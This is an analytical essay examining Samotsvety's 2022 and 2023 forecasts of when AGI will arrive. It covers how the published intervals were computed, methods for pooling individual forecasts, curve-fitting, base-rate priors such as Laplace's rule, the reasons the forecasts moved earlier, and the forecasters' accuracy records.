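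| Year of 90% | 79.65 years | 2110–2218 | 2062–2266 | 2008–2320 |

The published interval for the median date, 2024 to 2059, is the mean of 2041 plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations (about 17.6 years). If forecasters' median dates followed a bell curve with this mean and standard deviation, about 95% of them would fall in that interval. With so few answers, this description is approximate at best, and F9's date of 2060 falls just outside the interval.

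These intervals don't measure the group's uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. The 80% interval for the median date runs from 2030 to 2053, but Samotsvety was not 80% sure that AGI would arrive between those years. The group's averages give 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050, so only about 32% falls between 2030 and 2050. The remaining probability lies before 2030, after 2050 or on AGI never arriving.

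Each row of the table shows how uncertain one forecaster was. F4's 10% and 90% dates are 2025 and 2088, so F4 was 80% confident that AGI would arrive within those 63 years. For F7, the same range runs from 2026 to 2250. Both ranges are far longer than the published interval of 23 years.

The intervals aren't confidence intervals for the group's average either. A confidence interval for the average of a larger population would be based on the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers, here eight. For the median date, the standard error is about 3.2 years, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2035 to 2048. Even that interval would assume that the eight forecasters were a random sample and answered independently, but they belonged to one group and had met to discuss the question.

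The interval for the 90% year shows most clearly that the formula doesn't suit these answers. It begins in 2008, fifteen years before the group met, although the earliest of the six dates was 2075. The dates are spread very unevenly, with three at 2200 or later, but the formula extends the interval equally far below and above the mean.

### The two who never reach 90%

The forecasters' average year for reaching a 90% chance of AGI is 2164, but this excludes F1 and F6, who gave AGI less than a 90% chance of ever arriving. Excluding them makes the average look earlier than the group's overall opinion. If "never" counts as later than any date, the median of the eight answers falls between 2200 and 2250, several decades after the published average.

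In the footnotes to Yagudin and colleagues' post, F1 referred to catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, and called the estimate very uncertain. F6 referred to existential risks other than misaligned AI, and noted that these risks grow as more advanced AI systems become available and people use them, for example in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

F6 presumably left out misaligned AI because an AI able to overpower humanity would already be an AGI, or very nearly one. But a nuclear war caused by a weaker system's error could prevent AGI altogether. So in F6's view, progress towards AGI also increases the chance that nobody ever builds one.

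Unlike the FTX Foundation's definition, the 2023 wording has no rule that counts extinction caused by AI as AGI. The risk that a faulty AI system would cause a war that destroyed civilisation therefore lowered F6's answer under the 2023 definition, though it might have raised it under the earlier one.

F1 and F6, who had the two earliest median dates and the two highest probabilities for 2030, also thought there was at least a 10% chance that AGI would never come. F8 and F9, who expected it latest, both eventually reached 90%, leaving at most 10% for AGI never arriving. F4 was the most confident that AGI would arrive, with 93% by 2100. That left only 7% for permanent catastrophes, technical obstacles and arrival after 2100 combined.

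### The footnote on Taiwan

In another footnote, Yagudin and colleagues warned that the group's probability for 2030 depends significantly on whether China blockades or invades Taiwan in the relevant period. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced computer chips, which companies need to train large AI systems. A war or blockade could cut off the supply for years.

The group thought AGI by 2030 was "roughly 20% more likely" if no such conflict happened, and called this estimate highly uncertain. The wording could mean an increase of a fifth, which would raise the average from 31% to about 37%, or an increase of 20 percentage points, which would raise it to 51%.

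The first reading is much more plausible, because the second implies a much higher chance of conflict. Suppose that a conflict would rule out AGI by 2030. To bring the overall average down to 31%, the chance of conflict must be about 17% if the figure without a conflict is 37%, and about 39% if that figure is 51%. If a conflict would only make AGI less likely, the chance of conflict must be higher in both cases. For example, if a conflict would halve the probability of AGI, the first reading implies a chance of conflict of about 33%, and the second implies about 78%.

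The group attached the warning only to the figure for 2030. A conflict that delayed chip production for several years could easily determine whether AGI arrived by then, but it would change the probabilities for 2050 and 2100 much less.

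## How were the individual answers combined, and does the method matter?

In 2022, Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest answers to each question and averaged the rest as odds. In 2023, it published three kinds of average and did not mention dropping any answers. The method made little difference to the AGI forecasts, because hardly anyone gave a probability close to 0% or 100%. In one of the group's nuclear war forecasts, however, dropping the highest and lowest answers changed the result by a factor of nearly eight.

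### The 2022 rule

Samotsvety's survey post gives the rule in a single sentence. For each question, Lifland did the following:

1. Drop the highest answer and the lowest.
2. Convert each remaining probability p to odds, p/(1 − p). For example, 20% becomes odds of 0.25, and 50% becomes odds of 1.
3. Multiply the odds together and take the nth root, where n is the number of answers left. The result is the geometric mean of odds.
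4. Convert this result, o, back to a probability, o/(1 + o).

Suppose four forecasters answer 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%. Dropping the lowest and highest answers leaves 20% and 50%, with odds of 0.25 and 1. The square root of their product is 0.5, which converts to a pooled probability of 0.5/1.5, or 33%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result, so some writers call this method "averaging log odds".

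### Pooling the 2030 answers

For the second round, Yagudin and colleagues reported the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of odds. The eight probabilities of AGI by 2030 were 39%, 28%, 26%, 35%, 40%, 33%, 20% and 23%. The arithmetic mean is 30.5%, which Yagudin and colleagues rounded to 31%.

In the same order, the odds are 0.639, 0.389, 0.351, 0.538, 0.667, 0.493, 0.250 and 0.299. Their product is about 0.00115 and its eighth root is 0.429, so the pooled probability is 0.429/1.429, or 30.0%. The 2022 rule would have removed the 40% and 20% forecasts. The other six odds have a geometric mean of 0.437, which gives a pooled probability of 30.4%.

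| Method | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 30.5% | 62.5% | 80.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 30.0% | 63.0% | 82.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds, trimmed | 30.4% | 63.8% | 82.0% |

No two methods give results more than two percentage points apart, so the switch to untrimmed averages explains almost none of the rise between the rounds. With the 2022 rule, the group's probability of AGI by 2100 would still have risen from 73% to 82%.

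The geometric mean of the probabilities themselves is 29.7% for AGI arriving by 2030. The same calculation for AGI not arriving by then gives 69.2%, so the two figures add up to only 98.8%. Scaling them to total 100% turns 29.7% into 30.0%, which is the geometric mean of odds.

### One forecaster who is almost certain

A hypothetical group gives the same eight answers for 2030, except that its most confident member says 99%, or even 99.9%, instead of 40%.

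| Method | Most confident says 40% | Says 99% | Says 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 30.5% | 37.9% | 38.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 30.0% | 44.5% | 51.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds, trimmed | 30.4% | 30.4% | 30.4% |

When the member's answer rises from 99% to 99.9%, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds rises by seven percentage points because the member's odds go from 99 to 999. If the member said 100%, the odds would be infinite and the pooled forecast would be 100%, whatever the other seven answered. Trimming removes the extreme answer in every case.

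Something similar happened in October 2022, when seven forecasters estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London within a month if a nuclear conflict spread to NATO. *Samotsvety Nuclear Risk update October 2022* (Samotsvety, 2022) lists their answers, which ranged from 0.2% to 99.85%. The published figure was 14%, with trimming. Without trimming, the geometric mean of odds would have been 22% and the arithmetic mean 30%.

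The effect was larger in the March 2022 estimate of the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London within a month. *Samotsvety Nuclear Risk Forecasts* (Samotsvety, 2022) put the risk at 24 in a million with trimming and 3.1 in a million without. The lowest answer was one in ten billion, which outweighs several moderate answers on a scale of odds. The group chose the trimmed figure because the outliers were so extreme.

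### What trimming discards

Trimming protects a forecast from a member who misread the question, mistyped a number or was wildly overconfident. But it also discards the answer of a member who is an outlier because they have better information. Sempere, who wrote the October update, guessed that dropping the extremes filtered out the least accurate forecasts. That is plausible for a question about war in the next month, but nobody can yet check it for AGI.

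The answers that the rule drops still affect the result, because they determine which answers remain. Samotsvety gave the example of five estimates of 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The middle three have a geometric mean of 10. If the person who said 0.1 had not taken part, the rule would have dropped the 1 instead, and the result would have been 31.6.

Readers can undo the trimming in the 2022 survey, because Samotsvety published the number of forecasters, the pooled figures and the highest and lowest answers. Restoring the two dropped answers leaves the probability of AGI within 20 years at 32%, lowers the probability of AGI by 2100 from 73% to about 72%, and raises that of transformative AI from 81% to about 84%. The last change is the largest because one member answered 99.5%, or odds of 199 to 1.

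Trimming discards a larger share of the answers in a small group. The main figures are still based on nine people's answers, but the 26% for AGI within 20 years from the five members outside effective altruism may be based on only three. If one of those three had answered 40% instead of 26%, the pooled figure would have been 30%, close to the whole group's 32%. If one of the nine people behind the main figure had changed their odds by the same factor, that figure would have moved by less than two percentage points.

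### The case for pooling odds

Yagudin and colleagues cite "When pooling forecasts, use the geometric mean of odds", an article by Jaime Sevilla, who also co-wrote Epoch's review. Sevilla argues, in part, that the arithmetic mean wastes information from extreme forecasts. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) illustrates this with two pairs of forecasts. The arithmetic mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the mean of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, so making the lower forecast ten times smaller barely changes the result. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second.

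Adamczewski adds that this sensitivity is desirable only if the extreme predictions should be taken at face value. In the survey of AI researchers that Adamczewski analysed, many people answered 0% or 100%, so the geometric mean of odds was unusable. One remedy is to make extreme answers less extreme, for example by raising everything below 1% to 1%, but the result depends heavily on the cut-off. In that survey, the arithmetic mean was roughly equal to the geometric mean of odds after raising answers below 10% to 10% and lowering answers above 90% to 90%.

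Sevilla also argued from a property that statisticians call external Bayesianity, which means that pooling forecasts and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating first and then pooling. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. Pooling their odds gives 25%. A new AI system then appears, and both think its appearance is twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, each should double their odds, which raises their forecasts to 18% and 67%. Pooling the new odds gives 40%, and so does doubling the original pooled odds.

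With the arithmetic mean, updating each forecast and then averaging gives 42%, while averaging first and then updating gives 46%. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), which compares ways of combining language models' predictions, lists external Bayesianity, meaning that the order of these steps doesn't change the result, as an advantage of logarithmic pooling and sensitivity to probabilities near zero as a drawback.

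The argument is weaker than it looks, because the two forecasters shouldn't count equally once the new system has appeared. The one who gave AGI a 50% chance had thought such a system more likely, by a ratio of 1.5 to 1.1, so should get more weight. Weighting 67% and 18% in that ratio gives 46%, the same as averaging the forecasts before updating them. The arithmetic mean is therefore also consistent, provided that the weights change with the evidence.

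Evidence of accuracy is more persuasive. Ville Satopää and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, compared methods on 69 geopolitical questions that about 1,300 people had answered. Pooling odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median, and moving the pooled result further from 50% worked best. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes this last method as significantly better than the others in a large forecasting contest.

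A forecaster called SimonM later tested several methods on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions. The mean squared error was 0.138 for the arithmetic mean and 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds. Giving more weight to recent forecasts reduced the geometric mean's error to 0.116, so the weights mattered more than the type of average.

These tests cover questions that could be settled fairly soon. They support Samotsvety's choice as a sensible default, but can't show that it works best for AGI, because nobody has yet received feedback on that question. The choice also makes little difference when every answer is moderate. Sevilla estimated in simulations that the two averages usually differ by at most three percentage points if the individual probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, as all eight did for 2030.

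### The case for averaging probabilities

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean instead, partly because pooled odds may not produce a coherent set of probabilities. This happens with Samotsvety's answers. Pooling the eight forecasters' odds separately for each possibility gives 30.0% for AGI by 2030, 31.6% for after 2030 but by 2050, and 37.0% for later or never. These possibilities cover every case without overlap, but their probabilities add up to less than 99%. The arithmetic means are 30.5%, 32.0% and 37.5%, which add up to 100%.

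One fix is to scale the pooled figures up until they total 100%. In the discussion below *Average probabilities, not log odds*, its author replied that the probability of one event would then depend on which other questions the forecasters had answered. For a forecast over dates, it is easier to pool the probability of AGI by each year and subtract the earlier figure from the later one. This gives 33.0% for the years between 2030 and 2050, and the three figures total 100%. But the result depends on pooling "by 2050" rather than "between 2030 and 2050", a choice that makes no difference to the arithmetic mean.

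The arithmetic mean is also the right choice if exactly one forecaster has a sound model and nobody knows which. Epoch AI used this reasoning in its review when it took a weighted arithmetic mean of the explicit models, since each starts from different assumptions and the weights can represent the probability that those assumptions are correct. It pooled odds for the judgement-based forecasts, including Samotsvety's, because each person or group had already considered several models. Samotsvety's individual members are closer to these forecasters than to the explicit models.

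Another objection to pooling odds is that one unreliable forecaster can distort the result. Probabilities stay between 0 and 100%, so one bad answer among many can't move their arithmetic mean very far. Log odds have no limit, so a single answer can move their average by any amount. The 99.9% example showed this weakness, which is a good reason to trim extreme answers when pooling odds.

A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* objected with a lottery example. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make tickets look like a very good investment. Averaging the log odds gives about one in 20 million. Another commenter replied that the tenth person might be the only one who had looked up the relevant facts, and that you can't tell from the numbers alone which situation applies.

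A commenter also built a simulation in which a probability changed as news arrived and each imaginary expert saw it at a random moment. Experts who looked later knew more, and their forecasts tended to be more extreme. Pooling odds was more accurate than averaging probabilities, and its advantage grew when the news was more dramatic. The critic accepted that pooling odds did better for good reasons in this case. The commenter still considered such models weak evidence and thought that only tests in specific contexts could decide the question.

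The simulation's result depends on extreme forecasts coming from better-informed people. Nothing in Samotsvety's posts suggests that this was true of the AGI forecasts. The member who gave transformative AI a 99.5% chance may have had unusually good reasons, but the group didn't publish them.

### When forecasters share information

Both kinds of average fall between the lowest and highest answers, which can be wrong if the forecasters have separate evidence. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence against a claim, and each arrive at 25%. Someone with both sets of evidence should go down to 10%. But if the experts had started at 10% and each gone up to 25%, the combined evidence would justify 50%.

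The usual correction, called extremizing, is to push the pooled forecast away from its starting point. The right amount depends on how much the experts' information overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, showed mathematically that the pooled forecast needs no extremizing when experts have identical information and a lot when their information is independent. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) likewise found that the correction should shrink as forecasters' information overlaps more.

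Neyman and Roughgarden also calculated how much each method is guaranteed to improve on the starting estimate when nobody knows how the experts' information overlaps. They assumed that each additional expert's information adds less than the last. With seven experts, following one at random guarantees 14% of the possible improvement, averaging guarantees about 25%, and averaging and then extremizing guarantees about 31%. The last method requires a known starting estimate.

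*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) tentatively recommended the correction, based on Neyman's work. For large groups, it amounts to raising the pooled odds to a power of about 1.73. This would have changed Samotsvety's forecast far more than trimming did. The odds of AGI by 2030 would have fallen from 0.429 to 0.231, which lowers the probability from 30% to 19%, below any of the eight forecasters' answers.

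That calculation assumes that 50% is the natural starting point for AGI by 2030, which is hard to defend. One model in Epoch's review, based mainly on how long AI research has gone on without producing AGI, gives a 6% chance of AGI by 2030. If the starting point is 6%, the eight forecasters' pooled forecast is above it, so the same correction raises that forecast to about 63%. The correction could therefore produce either 19% or 63%, depending on an assumption that nobody can test.

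The members had also discussed the same report on AI risk and met to talk through their forecasts. Because they shared much of their information, their combined forecast needed little extremizing. The group knew that it could extremize. In a footnote to its March 2022 nuclear forecast, Samotsvety mentioned that Sevilla had since proposed a more complex method, but said that it did not yet fully understand the method and thought it more prone to overfitting, meaning that it might work better on past data than on new questions. Leaving the pooled odds unadjusted was the more cautious choice for forecasts about AGI.

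### The logarithmic fit

Two readers reworked the 2023 forecasts within days. On the day of publication, a commenter called EdoArad plotted the answers in Yagudin and colleagues' table and noticed that the probability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time since 2022. EdoArad then fitted a formula, leaving out the two entries marked "N/A", where F1 and F6 had given no year for a 90% chance:

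P(AGI by year y) = ½ log₁₀(y − 2022) − 0.15

Each doubling of the time since 2022 adds about 15 percentage points. For 2030, eight years after 2022, the logarithm is 0.90, so the probability is 0.45 minus 0.15, or 30%. The formula gives negative probabilities before 2024 and exceeds 100% after 2221, so it can only summarise the years in between. EdoArad acknowledged that a curve with limits at 0% and 100% would be better.

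EdoArad also explained why a geometric mean can make sense for dates. A forecaster is probably about as likely to be wrong by a factor of two in one direction as in the other, for instance by expecting AGI in 20 years when the right answer is 10 or 40. This reasoning applies to the number of years from now, but the post's geometric means appear to use calendar years. Numbers such as 2034 and 2060 are so close in proportion that their geometric mean is almost identical to their arithmetic mean.

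If each date is instead counted as a number of years from 2023, the geometric mean of the median dates is about 2040, compared with the published 2041. Six forecasters also gave a year by which they put the probability at 90%, and the geometric mean of those dates is about 2143 instead of 2163. The method matters more for the 90% dates because the longest wait was over four times the shortest.

### The Gamma curves and the 28% figure

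Two days after EdoArad, David Atkinson posted the curve-fitting results that Epoch's review uses. He used Gamma curves, which statisticians often use for waiting times. A Gamma curve starts at zero and rises towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers determine its shape. Atkinson combined the curves by taking the geometric mean of odds.

| Method | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Year of 10% | Year of 50% | Year of 90% |
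|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the answers | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |
| EdoArad's logarithmic fit | 30% | 57% | 79% | 2025 | 2042 | 2148 |
| Atkinson's Gamma curves | 28% | 59% | 89% | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 |

Epoch AI fitted curves to the forecasts so that it could compare them, even though they answered different questions and some consisted of only two points. But it warns in its review that the method involves subjective choices and probably misrepresents some of the forecasters' beliefs.

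The Gamma curves differ most clearly from the individual answers at the early end, where they give AGI a 10% chance by 2024, although none of the eight forecasters gave a date before 2025. The curves give an 89% chance by 2100, while the forecasters' average was 81% and only two went above 89%. The combined median date of 2043 is later than six of the eight individual medians.

The shape of the curves explains much of this. A Gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but generally not through a third, and Samotsvety's forecasters gave as many as six. The curve must also approach 100% eventually, but two of the forecasters thought AGI might never arrive. F1, for example, gave 39% by 2030, 75% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. A Gamma curve through the first two points would be above 90% by 2100.

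Adamczewski found the same kind of problem in the survey of AI researchers. When a Gamma curve fitted someone's three answers badly, it missed the 10% or 90% point but never the 50% point. Replacing the Gamma curves with more flexible ones that matched every answer barely changed the combined forecast, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable. Samotsvety had only eight forecasters, so a few bad fits could change its combined forecast more.

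The best figure for what Samotsvety's members thought about AGI by 2030 is 30% or 31%, depending on the type of average. The 28% figure is more suitable for comparisons with the other forecasts in Epoch's review, many of which went through the same curve-fitting.

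## Why did the dates move earlier within four months?

In September 2022, Samotsvety's members gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years, by late 2042. Their January 2023 answers imply about a 50% chance by the same date. The group attributed the increase to further thought, less reliance on base rates and experience with new AI systems. The definition of AGI had also changed, which makes it harder to tell how much the members had changed their minds.

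### The size of the change

Nobody asked the January forecasters about 2042, so readers have to interpolate. The average forecast was 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050, a rise of 1.6 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach 50% by 2042.

The forecasters' median dates allow a finer estimate of the chance of AGI by 2042. F1 gave a 50% chance by 2034 and 75% by 2050, and a straight line between those points gives about 63% by 2042. The same method puts the eight forecasters between 36% and 63%, with an average of 52%. The lowest estimate is above the group's September figure, although at least one member had answered 10% then.

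The probability of AGI by 2100 rose less, from 73% to 82% when the members' forecasts are pooled as odds. The members therefore mostly changed how soon they expected AGI.

Yagudin and colleagues called the September figures "a bit lower", which is fair for 2100 but understates the change for 2042. Epoch AI described the new timelines as "significantly shorter". Van der Merwe and Stafforini also called the change a shortening of timelines in issue #7 of their newsletter, *Future Matters*. Stafforini had taken part in both rounds.

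### The group's reasons

First, the members had had more time to weigh the arguments. They discussed, among other things, how much to worry about selection effects, since the arguments reaching them might be a biased sample. That worry is normally a reason to distrust claims that AGI is near, so it can't by itself explain why the dates moved earlier. Perhaps some members decided they had been discounting such claims too heavily, but Yagudin and colleagues don't say.

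The group had also moved away from base rates (the outside view) and towards what it called "more direct considerations" (the inside view). These included how AI would progress year by year, and how likely a slowdown or a war between China and Taiwan was. A slowdown or a war would delay AGI, so of these, only the members' expectations of progress could have moved the dates earlier. Epoch AI thought the move to inside views was a large factor in the change.

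The year-by-year thinking was fairly informal, at least in Yagudin's case. When a reader asked in a comment on Yagudin and colleagues' post whether the group was also making one-year forecasts about AI, Yagudin had recorded some "soft expectations" about the next generation of language models and encouraged others to do the same, but had not yet written down expectations for each year in reasonable detail.

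The third reason was new evidence. Members had spent a lot of time using the latest systems and had seen other people build applications on them. Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI, and van der Merwe and Stafforini soon reported a new investment of $10 billion.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, between the September and January rounds. Yagudin and colleagues don't name it, but the members had very probably used it. OpenAI (2022) said it could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and challenge incorrect premises. Those conversational abilities matter more for passing a Turing test, the January milestone, than for transforming the economy, the September one. ChatGPT may therefore have raised the January answers more than it would have raised answers to the September question.

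However, forecasters could reach similar numbers without ChatGPT. On 11 October 2022, seven weeks before its release, the Metaculus community forecast for AGI was 29% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 83% by 2100, according to Epoch AI's review. Samotsvety's January averages were all within about two percentage points of those figures. The definitions differ, so the close match is partly a coincidence, but it suggests the group may have been catching up with a view others already held.

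### Laplace's rule

Yagudin and colleagues wrote that some members still gave substantial weight to two base-rate methods. The older one comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far.

Applying his rule to AGI means treating each year of research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. The rule assumes that the chance of success is the same every year but unknown, and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first trial. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2), as if one success and one failure had been added to the record.

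People usually date the start of AI research to a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counting 1957 to 2022 gives 66 failures, so the chance of AGI in 2023 is 1/68, or 1.5%. The chance of failure is 67/68 in the first year, 68/69 in the second if the first fails, and so on. Over m years, most of the terms cancel:

67/68 × 68/69 × … × (66 + m)/(67 + m) = 67/(67 + m)

The chance of at least one success is therefore m/(67 + m), or m/(n + m + 1) for n past failures. This gives 8/75, or 11%, by 2030, 29% by 2050 and 54% by 2100. The median date is 2089, because under this rule the median is always about as far in the future as the start of the research is in the past.

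The only evidence this calculation uses is the number of years without AGI, so new AI systems don't affect it. Each additional year without AGI slightly lowers the probability that it will arrive by a fixed date. At the end of 2021, the calculation gave a 24% chance of AGI by 2042, and a year later it gave 23%. A member who relied only on this calculation would not have moved to earlier dates between September and January.

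The rule's main weakness is that it gives probabilities that are too high at the beginning of the research. Davidson (2021) pointed out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that someone using the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. Counting each month as a trial, instead of each year, would raise the ten-year figure to 99%.

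The length of a trial matters much less after decades of failure. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) derived a version that doesn't depend on trial length. After T years without success, the chance of success in the next t years is t/(T + t). For AGI this gives 11%, 30% and 54%, almost the same as before. Sevilla and Erdil warned that their version is also too optimistic when there is good reason to expect a long wait, unless the record of failures is long enough to outweigh that reason.

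### Semi-informative priors

Davidson, who worked at Open Philanthropy, kept the idea of repeated trials but let the user choose four inputs:

- the chance of success on the first trial
- how quickly failures should lower that chance
- the year in which serious research began
- what counts as a trial

The first input, the chance of developing AGI in the first year, matters most. To estimate it, Davidson looked at how long people had taken to develop other ambitious technologies and to resolve famous mathematical conjectures, and how often a technology had transformed work and society. These comparisons suggested a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as the central estimate. Davidson considered them all fairly weak evidence.

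If the first-year chance is 1/N and the other inputs stay the same, the chance of AGI within m more years becomes m/(N + n + m − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Raising N from 2 to 300 lowers the probability to 2% by 2030, 7% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. Sixty-six years of failure reduce the annual chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 366, because someone who started with this estimate would have expected AGI to take centuries.

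Davidson then replaced calendar years with other kinds of trial, such as each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or each 1% increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system. Both were growing fast, so there would be many more trials before any given date. The central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% using calendar years, 8% using research effort and 15% using computation. Combining these with some chance that AGI is impossible gave 8%, and other plausible inputs gave 1% to 18%.

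Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives the combined forecast for other years. The table compares this forecast with Laplace's rule and the group's own figures.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2042 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's framework | 6% | – | 11% | 20% |
| Laplace's rule | 11% | 23% | 29% | 54% |
| Samotsvety, September 2022 | – | 32% | – | 73% |
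| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 31% | about 50% | 63% | 81% |

Sempere had defended Laplace's rule in March 2021, in the comments on Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). Sempere noted that the researchers at Dartmouth had been extremely optimistic, so a high starting probability might not be absurd. Sempere also suspected Davidson of counting the same evidence twice, because we know that AGI is a "highly ambitious" goal partly from 65 years of work that have not achieved it, and the rule already takes those years into account.

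Davidson replied that even in a list of unusually quick technological advances, the average milestone had taken more than 50 years. Davidson also described someone who starts by putting 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on Laplace's rule. The rule gives such a high chance of early success that, by 2020, the lack of success should make this person more than 90% sure that AGI is impossible. But Davidson accepted that knowing about the failures might have made the preferred range too low.

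Davidson's objection to the rule is convincing, but that doesn't make the lower figures good forecasts of AGI. Davidson deliberately left out how capable AI systems already were and how fast they were improving, and intended the result as a starting point for people to update. The members therefore used the method reasonably when they moved towards direct evidence.

A change in how much the members trusted base rates could explain the whole shift. Suppose a member gives three-quarters of the weight to Laplace's rule, which implies 23% by 2042, and one-quarter to a detailed view of AI progress, which implies 60%. The weighted average is 32%. If the member reverses the weights, the average rises to 51%, though neither estimate has changed.

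### Sempere's doubts about the arguments

Persuasive people can influence a forecaster's picture of how AI will progress, though they can't slant a count of the years without AGI. Sempere wrote about this kind of influence in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, published in the same month as the second round. Although Sempere considered the risk important, the essay objects to very high estimates of the danger, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. It criticises arguments that rely on long chains of imprecise concepts, as well as social pressure within the community that makes those arguments.

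The essay is mainly about the selection effects that the group had discussed. A small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AGI is dangerous, and no comparable community had worked on the opposite case. One member of Samotsvety compared this to Christian theology, which has far more full-time defenders than full-time critics. People who find the case for AI risk absurd usually work on something else, so the strongest objections may never appear in writing.

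Other members disagreed with parts of this. A reader replied that the imbalance matters less in an old debate, where both sides have already found most of the important arguments. That is a fair point about arguments in general, but it applies less to claims about systems that were only a few months old.

Sempere mainly criticized high estimates of existential risk, but also wrote that AGI soon did not seem particularly likely. Sempere gave a 40% chance that advanced, power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable by 2070, while all eight January forecasters gave at least a 44% chance of AGI by 2050. If Sempere was one of the eight, the gap probably comes from the different milestones.

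Sempere also listed ways to form a view without relying on the community's arguments, including using the latest models. The group's third reason for changing its forecast is therefore less open to this criticism than the other two.

### A change of mind or a change of question?

Yagudin and colleagues attributed the shift entirely to new thinking and new evidence. They didn't discuss the new definition, which would have led to an earlier forecast from any member who expected AI to pass the test before it transformed the economy.

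The January average reaches 32% in about 2031, so the new definition could explain the whole change for 2042 only if the members expected a delay of about 11 years between the two milestones. A delay of three years would explain about five of the 18 percentage points. If they expected the economic effects first and read the new definition literally, that change in definition would have lowered their answers instead.

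Differences in who took part can't easily explain the change either. Even if the three members who dropped out after September had all given the lowest answer, 10%, the pooled September figure for the other eight would have been about 45%, still below January's 52%. Turnover could have had a larger effect if newcomers submitted some of the anonymous January forecasts.

Discussion at the January meeting could have brought the answers closer together, which would fit the disappearance of the very low ones, but it doesn't explain why the average rose. The pooling method hardly matters, since applying the September rule to the January answers would give 53% by 2042 instead of 52%.

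A real change of mind is therefore the most likely explanation for most of the shift. Readers can't tell how much of the rest came from the definition, the membership or the discussion, because the group published no individual answers from September. They also can't tell how much of the change of mind came from ChatGPT and how much from trusting base rates less. If the January forecasters had also answered the September question, readers could have measured the effect of the definition directly.

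## How much trust has the group earned on this question?

When Samotsvety's members forecast AGI, they had excellent records on questions about the coming months but little record on questions about the coming decades. Readers therefore have to judge how much of the members' short-term skill carries over to long-term forecasts, and whether they knew enough about AI to make up for their lack of a long-term record.

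### The accuracy record

Samotsvety publishes the founders' two winning results on Foretell (later called INFER) as relative scores, which compare a team's errors with those of other forecasters. Lower scores are better, and a negative score means the team's errors were smaller than the other forecasters'.

| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team | "Pro Forecasters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | – |
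| 2021 | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 |

Scott Alexander wrote that the group was "around twice as good as the next-best team" by this measure. The scores in the table would make it about 15 times as good in 2020 and almost four times as good in 2021. These ratios mean little because they depend heavily on how close the runner-up's score is to zero. The 2021 score is also lower than anyone could get on a single question, so it must be a total over many questions, and a team could increase its lead by answering more of them as well as by being more accurate.

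By September 2022, members held the first four places in INFER's all-time ranking. Vox, as quoted by Samotsvety, found that the gap between them and fifth place was bigger than the gap between fifth and tenth. The founders' places in each season are less clear. The team summary lists them as fifth, sixth and seventh in 2020, but Lifland claims first place in both seasons in his own entry, updated in 2024. The platform may have revised its rankings as more questions reached their deadlines.

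Good Judgment Open gives a better idea of individual accuracy. It uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08, if it happens and 0.8² + 0.8², or 1.28, if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

Nine of the people who took part in at least one of the AGI rounds list a score from the site:

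| Forecaster | Brier score | Median forecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Mann | 0.156 | 0.246 | 0.63 |
| Tolga Bilge | 0.164 | 0.254 | 0.65 |
| Misha Yagudin | 0.185 | 0.275 | 0.67 |
| Nuño Sempere | 0.206 | 0.290 | 0.71 |
| Jared Leibowich | 0.220 | 0.303 | 0.73 |
| Vidur Kapur | 0.276 | 0.372 | 0.74 |
| Greg Justice | 0.191 | 0.251 | 0.76 |
| Eli Lifland | 0.230 | 0.301 | 0.76 |
| Juan Cambeiro | 0.250 | 0.317 | 0.79 |

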